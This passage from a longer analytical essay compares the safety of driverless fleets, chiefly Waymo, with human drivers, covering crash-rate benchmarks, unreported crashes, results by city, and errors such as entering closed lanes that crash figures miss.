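Bus camera footage doesn't show whether these drivers knew the law. Some probably knew it and ignored it. Others may have been looking at the traffic, or may have thought the rule didn't apply to vehicles coming the other way. Only a small share of ticketed drivers got a second ticket, but that doesn't show whether they knew the law the first time, since a fine could teach someone the rule or simply make them obey a rule they already knew.

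It is also hard to compare people with self-driving cars at closed lanes. People enter work zones because they are drunk or distracted, misread the cones, or want to skip a queue. A count of intrusions can't be compared with Waymo's 11 incidents in the autumn unless it separates these causes and includes the drivers who merged correctly. Most people in Martens's no-entry experiment did miss a closure, but they had just driven that road many times, and a sign is much easier to miss than a row of cones with flashing lights.

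Floods are different because drivers usually see the water. The US National Weather Service has campaigned for years under the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown" because people keep driving into floodwater and dying. Some misjudge the depth or the force of the current, which is a failure of understanding. Others suspect the danger but want to get home. The deaths alone don't give a failure rate, because many people who drive into deep water survive and many others turn back. A Waymo car reportedly made a similar mistake in San Antonio.

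A traffic authority that cares only about harm can count all of these failures alike. But a driver who understands a school bus's stop arm and ignores it adds to the human failure rate without showing that people generalise poorly.

### How human skill carries over

People can use some of their knowledge immediately on a new road. They don't have to relearn what a lorry is or that a child hidden behind it still exists, and they can often infer what someone wants from their actions, as Hogan did at his first traffic break. They can also follow a verbal instruction the first time they hear it. Most of this knowledge comes from outside driving, which supports LeCun's claim that models trained only on driving are missing something.

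New surroundings can make a driver more alert. In a simulator study reviewed by Intini and colleagues, people made 20 journeys over three months and gradually drove faster and with less effort. These effects largely disappeared when the researchers switched them to an unfamiliar road. An experienced driver can therefore treat novelty as a warning before knowing what is wrong. The networks that adapted to Singapore had no equivalent of slowing down because a street looked strange, although Waymo's June update did slow its cars when they detected a possible work zone.

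Drivers need practice to judge gaps and anticipate hazards, though general knowledge reduces how much they need. They also have to learn local signs and customs, which may take only one explanation. The studies of visitors suggest that many drivers set off without getting one.

Drivers can also make mistakes in a new place because it looks like one they know. They learn from experience what speed feels comfortable on a certain kind of road, and Intini and colleagues suggest that they may carry that speed over to similar roads they have never driven. In Martens's experiment, some drivers had practised on roads that only resembled the one where the no-entry sign appeared, and most of them missed the sign too.

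## Crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floodwater, but nobody has counted how often they handle these situations correctly. Crashes are easier to count, and on that measure the largest driverless fleet does much better than human drivers. When Potter reported California's freeway ban in November 2026, he also cited Waymo's latest claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A fleet can have that record and still drive into closed lanes, because crash figures leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash.

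### Building a fair comparison

The basic calculation compares crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes ÷ fleet miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Crashes should be measured per mile because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the rate per million miles was falling. The rate should also exclude trips with a test driver, who would prevent some crashes.

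Comparing human drivers with a driverless fleet requires counting each human-driven vehicle in a crash, because a robotaxi that collides with a human driver adds only one to its fleet's total. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts as two. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower rate as the human benchmark would make a fleet look much worse than it is.

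The human benchmark also has to reflect the mix of roads the fleet drives on. Suppose people have one crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and five in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. For a fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.8. Waymo adjusts its human benchmarks this way and leaves out freeways. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage records are annual averages.

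Human drivers don't report all their crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Until June 2025, companies with driverless cars had to report any physical contact. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 to account for the unreported 32%.

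### Waymo's own results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious injury crashes and airbag deployments than the human benchmarks. Crashes between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction, and those that caused injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

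Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its percentages imply about 3 serious crashes instead of the 58 expected with human drivers, and 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. If the human benchmarks are exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 79% to 85% for injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

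Waymo chose the methods, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can check the results. Airbag deployments are a useful check because recording one takes less judgement than recording a complaint of pain. Waymo had about 80 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, 82% fewer than the 437 expected.

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this benchmark far too low. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human average, so careful drivers would match it only if their injury rate were 82% below that average.

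### An independent count

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. To deal with unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

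That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical of the result. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller Waymo sample, so the comparison isn't weakened by the far greater distance people drove in the same places and years, 222 billion miles. With 64 crashes, the margin is roughly 2/√64, or 25% of Waymo's rate.

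A more serious limitation is that the companies supplied both the mileage and the crash accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found signs that the wording of such accounts matters. Jang used a language model to identify from the accounts which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless or test car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them.

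Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had no occupants. Jang calculated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. They can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

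The two comparisons disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds and about 76% fewer with injuries. Much of the disagreement comes from the human crash rates used as benchmarks. If I remove the correction for unreported crashes from Waymo's figures, its human injury rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost equal those from IIHS, but its rate for San Francisco is still about 3.6 times the IIHS rate.

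The areas differ because IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. With the IIHS benchmark and the usual correction, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64%. That is still large, but a city's result can depend heavily on which human miles it is compared with.

### Newly entered cities

If a driving system needed a lot of local experience, Waymo's crash rate should be higher in the cities it entered recently. The table shows Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to June 2026.

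| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five cities. Austin has the lowest crash rate and Atlanta the second highest, so the newer cities show no clear pattern. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, and its interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 includes every other city's rate.

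The first months of service have little effect on these totals, because a fleet drives far more miles later. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so about a third of the miles in the table date from the following six months.

Teoh and colleagues break their results down by year, which helps a little. The table shows police-reportable crashes and driverless miles.

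| City | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1 in 0.33 million | 0 in 0.45 million | 10 in 6.52 million | 20 in 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | – | 0 in 0.07 million | 6 in 2.46 million | 19 in 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | – | – | 0 in 0.14 million | 6 in 5.03 million |
| Austin | – | – | – | 2 in 0.56 million |

In each city's first two years in this table (one year for Austin), Waymo had 15 crashes in 9.0 million miles, or 1.7 per million, compared with 1.2 per million afterwards. The early rate was about 1.4 times the later one, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.5, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it might come from older software rather than unfamiliar streets. Comparing cities within 2024 partly avoids that problem. Austin had by far the highest rate that year, but its two crashes are too few to support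 a conclusion.

The published totals can't show whether crash rates are higher in new cities or in the first months there. Data from a single city may never be enough. If the normal rate were 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a new city doubled it, a fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and by then its first months would be long over. Researchers would have to combine data from many launches, including each city's monthly miles, crashes and software version.

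They would also need data from the places Waymo's comparison leaves out. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, but the company shows results only for the five with enough miles for a statistical comparison. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall safety, but it excludes the newest cities. Records of supervised driving before each launch would also help.

### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

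IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the study calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the study, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is a good record.

Tesla claims that its supervised system drives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision away from highways, compared with 0.23 million for a general benchmark, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. That would be about 85% fewer minor collisions per mile, but the figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. Tesla also doesn't match the benchmark to similar cars and drivers, and people may switch the system off where driving is hardest. The Los Angeles Times reports that a federal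 investigation of Tesla's Cybercab began the day after the car launched in Austin, but this doesn't provide a crash rate.

An earlier comparison suggests that Waymo's results don't apply to every driverless fleet. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco than for Waymo's. The samples were small, at about 750,000 miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo.

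Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data and so covers every company that reports crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, and in rear-end crashes the driverless car was rarely the one behind. The rear-end result also held when Jang excluded the company that dominates the data, but the uncertainty interval was very wide. This method can't show whether any company's cars crash less often overall.

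### Fewer crashes, stranger mistakes

The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid help explain how they can be safer on average and still fail in odd ways. The figures below show Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026 and the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
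| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Many human crashes happen in familiar situations, when a driver looks away, drives too fast or misjudges a gap. A computer that constantly watches in every direction can prevent many of them without needing to understand unusual situations. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh says that the cars don't get drunk or distracted and that "They have never run off the road into trees". Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because the driver behind is usually the one who fails to stop. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes IIHS counted, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

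A driverless car that misreads a scene often doesn't crash. It may fail to recognise a closed lane, for example, but still detect a lorry parked in it and brake. Suppose human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, all in ordinary traffic, and a driverless fleet avoids 90% of them. Suppose the fleet also misreads an unusual scene once every 10,000 miles, and one in a thousand of those errors causes an injury crash. The fleet would then have 0.38 + 0.1, or 0.48, injury crashes per million miles, which is 87% below the human rate. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than four million miles a week. Over four million miles, the hypothetical fleet would misread about 400 scenes.

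Waymo argues that its cars must handle many of the challenging situations people face, because otherwise its crash rate would be higher. This is a good argument for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, where a driver who reacts badly may hit someone. It is much weaker for school buses and police traffic breaks, where a car can do the wrong thing many times without hitting anyone. The low crash rate is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's system drives well in common traffic, but weak evidence that it generalises to rare scenes.

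The lack of collisions also doesn't prove that these errors are harmless. Even if the 11 autumn entries into closed freeway lanes were independent, the fact that none caused a collision would be consistent with an almost one-in-four chance that the next entry will.

### Harm without a collision

Crash statistics also omit harm that involves no contact with the car, such as a patient getting worse because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle, which matches how police record human drivers' crashes.

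*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. They included blocked emergency crews and close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. In one flood, a passenger escaped through the car's window.

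Some of these problems have little to do with how the software generalises. For example, a sleeping passenger is a problem because the car has no driver to wake them. Others, such as failing to yield to pedestrians, may come from learned perception or planning, but complaints rarely include enough detail to tell.

CNN's collection of incidents can't provide a rate, because people are much more likely to report bad trips than uneventful ones. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. Neither CNN nor Waymo has comparable figures for human drivers, who also block bike lanes and ignore pedestrians. Regular reports of near misses would help, but an Arizona bill to require them failed.

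### Deaths and freeways

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of publishing a separate comparison, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but the national rate is a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways.

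In the IIHS data for city streets, human-driven vehicles were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about six in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with half the human rate would have about three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so three wouldn't be enough to establish that Waymo is safer. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that people caused, so they don't test for new kinds that the software might cause.

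The comparison also reflects where and when Waymo chooses to drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo can suspend its service when a flood makes driving harder, while many people still have to drive home.

The 95% and 82% figures exclude freeway driving, which California's order of November 2026 concerned. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.
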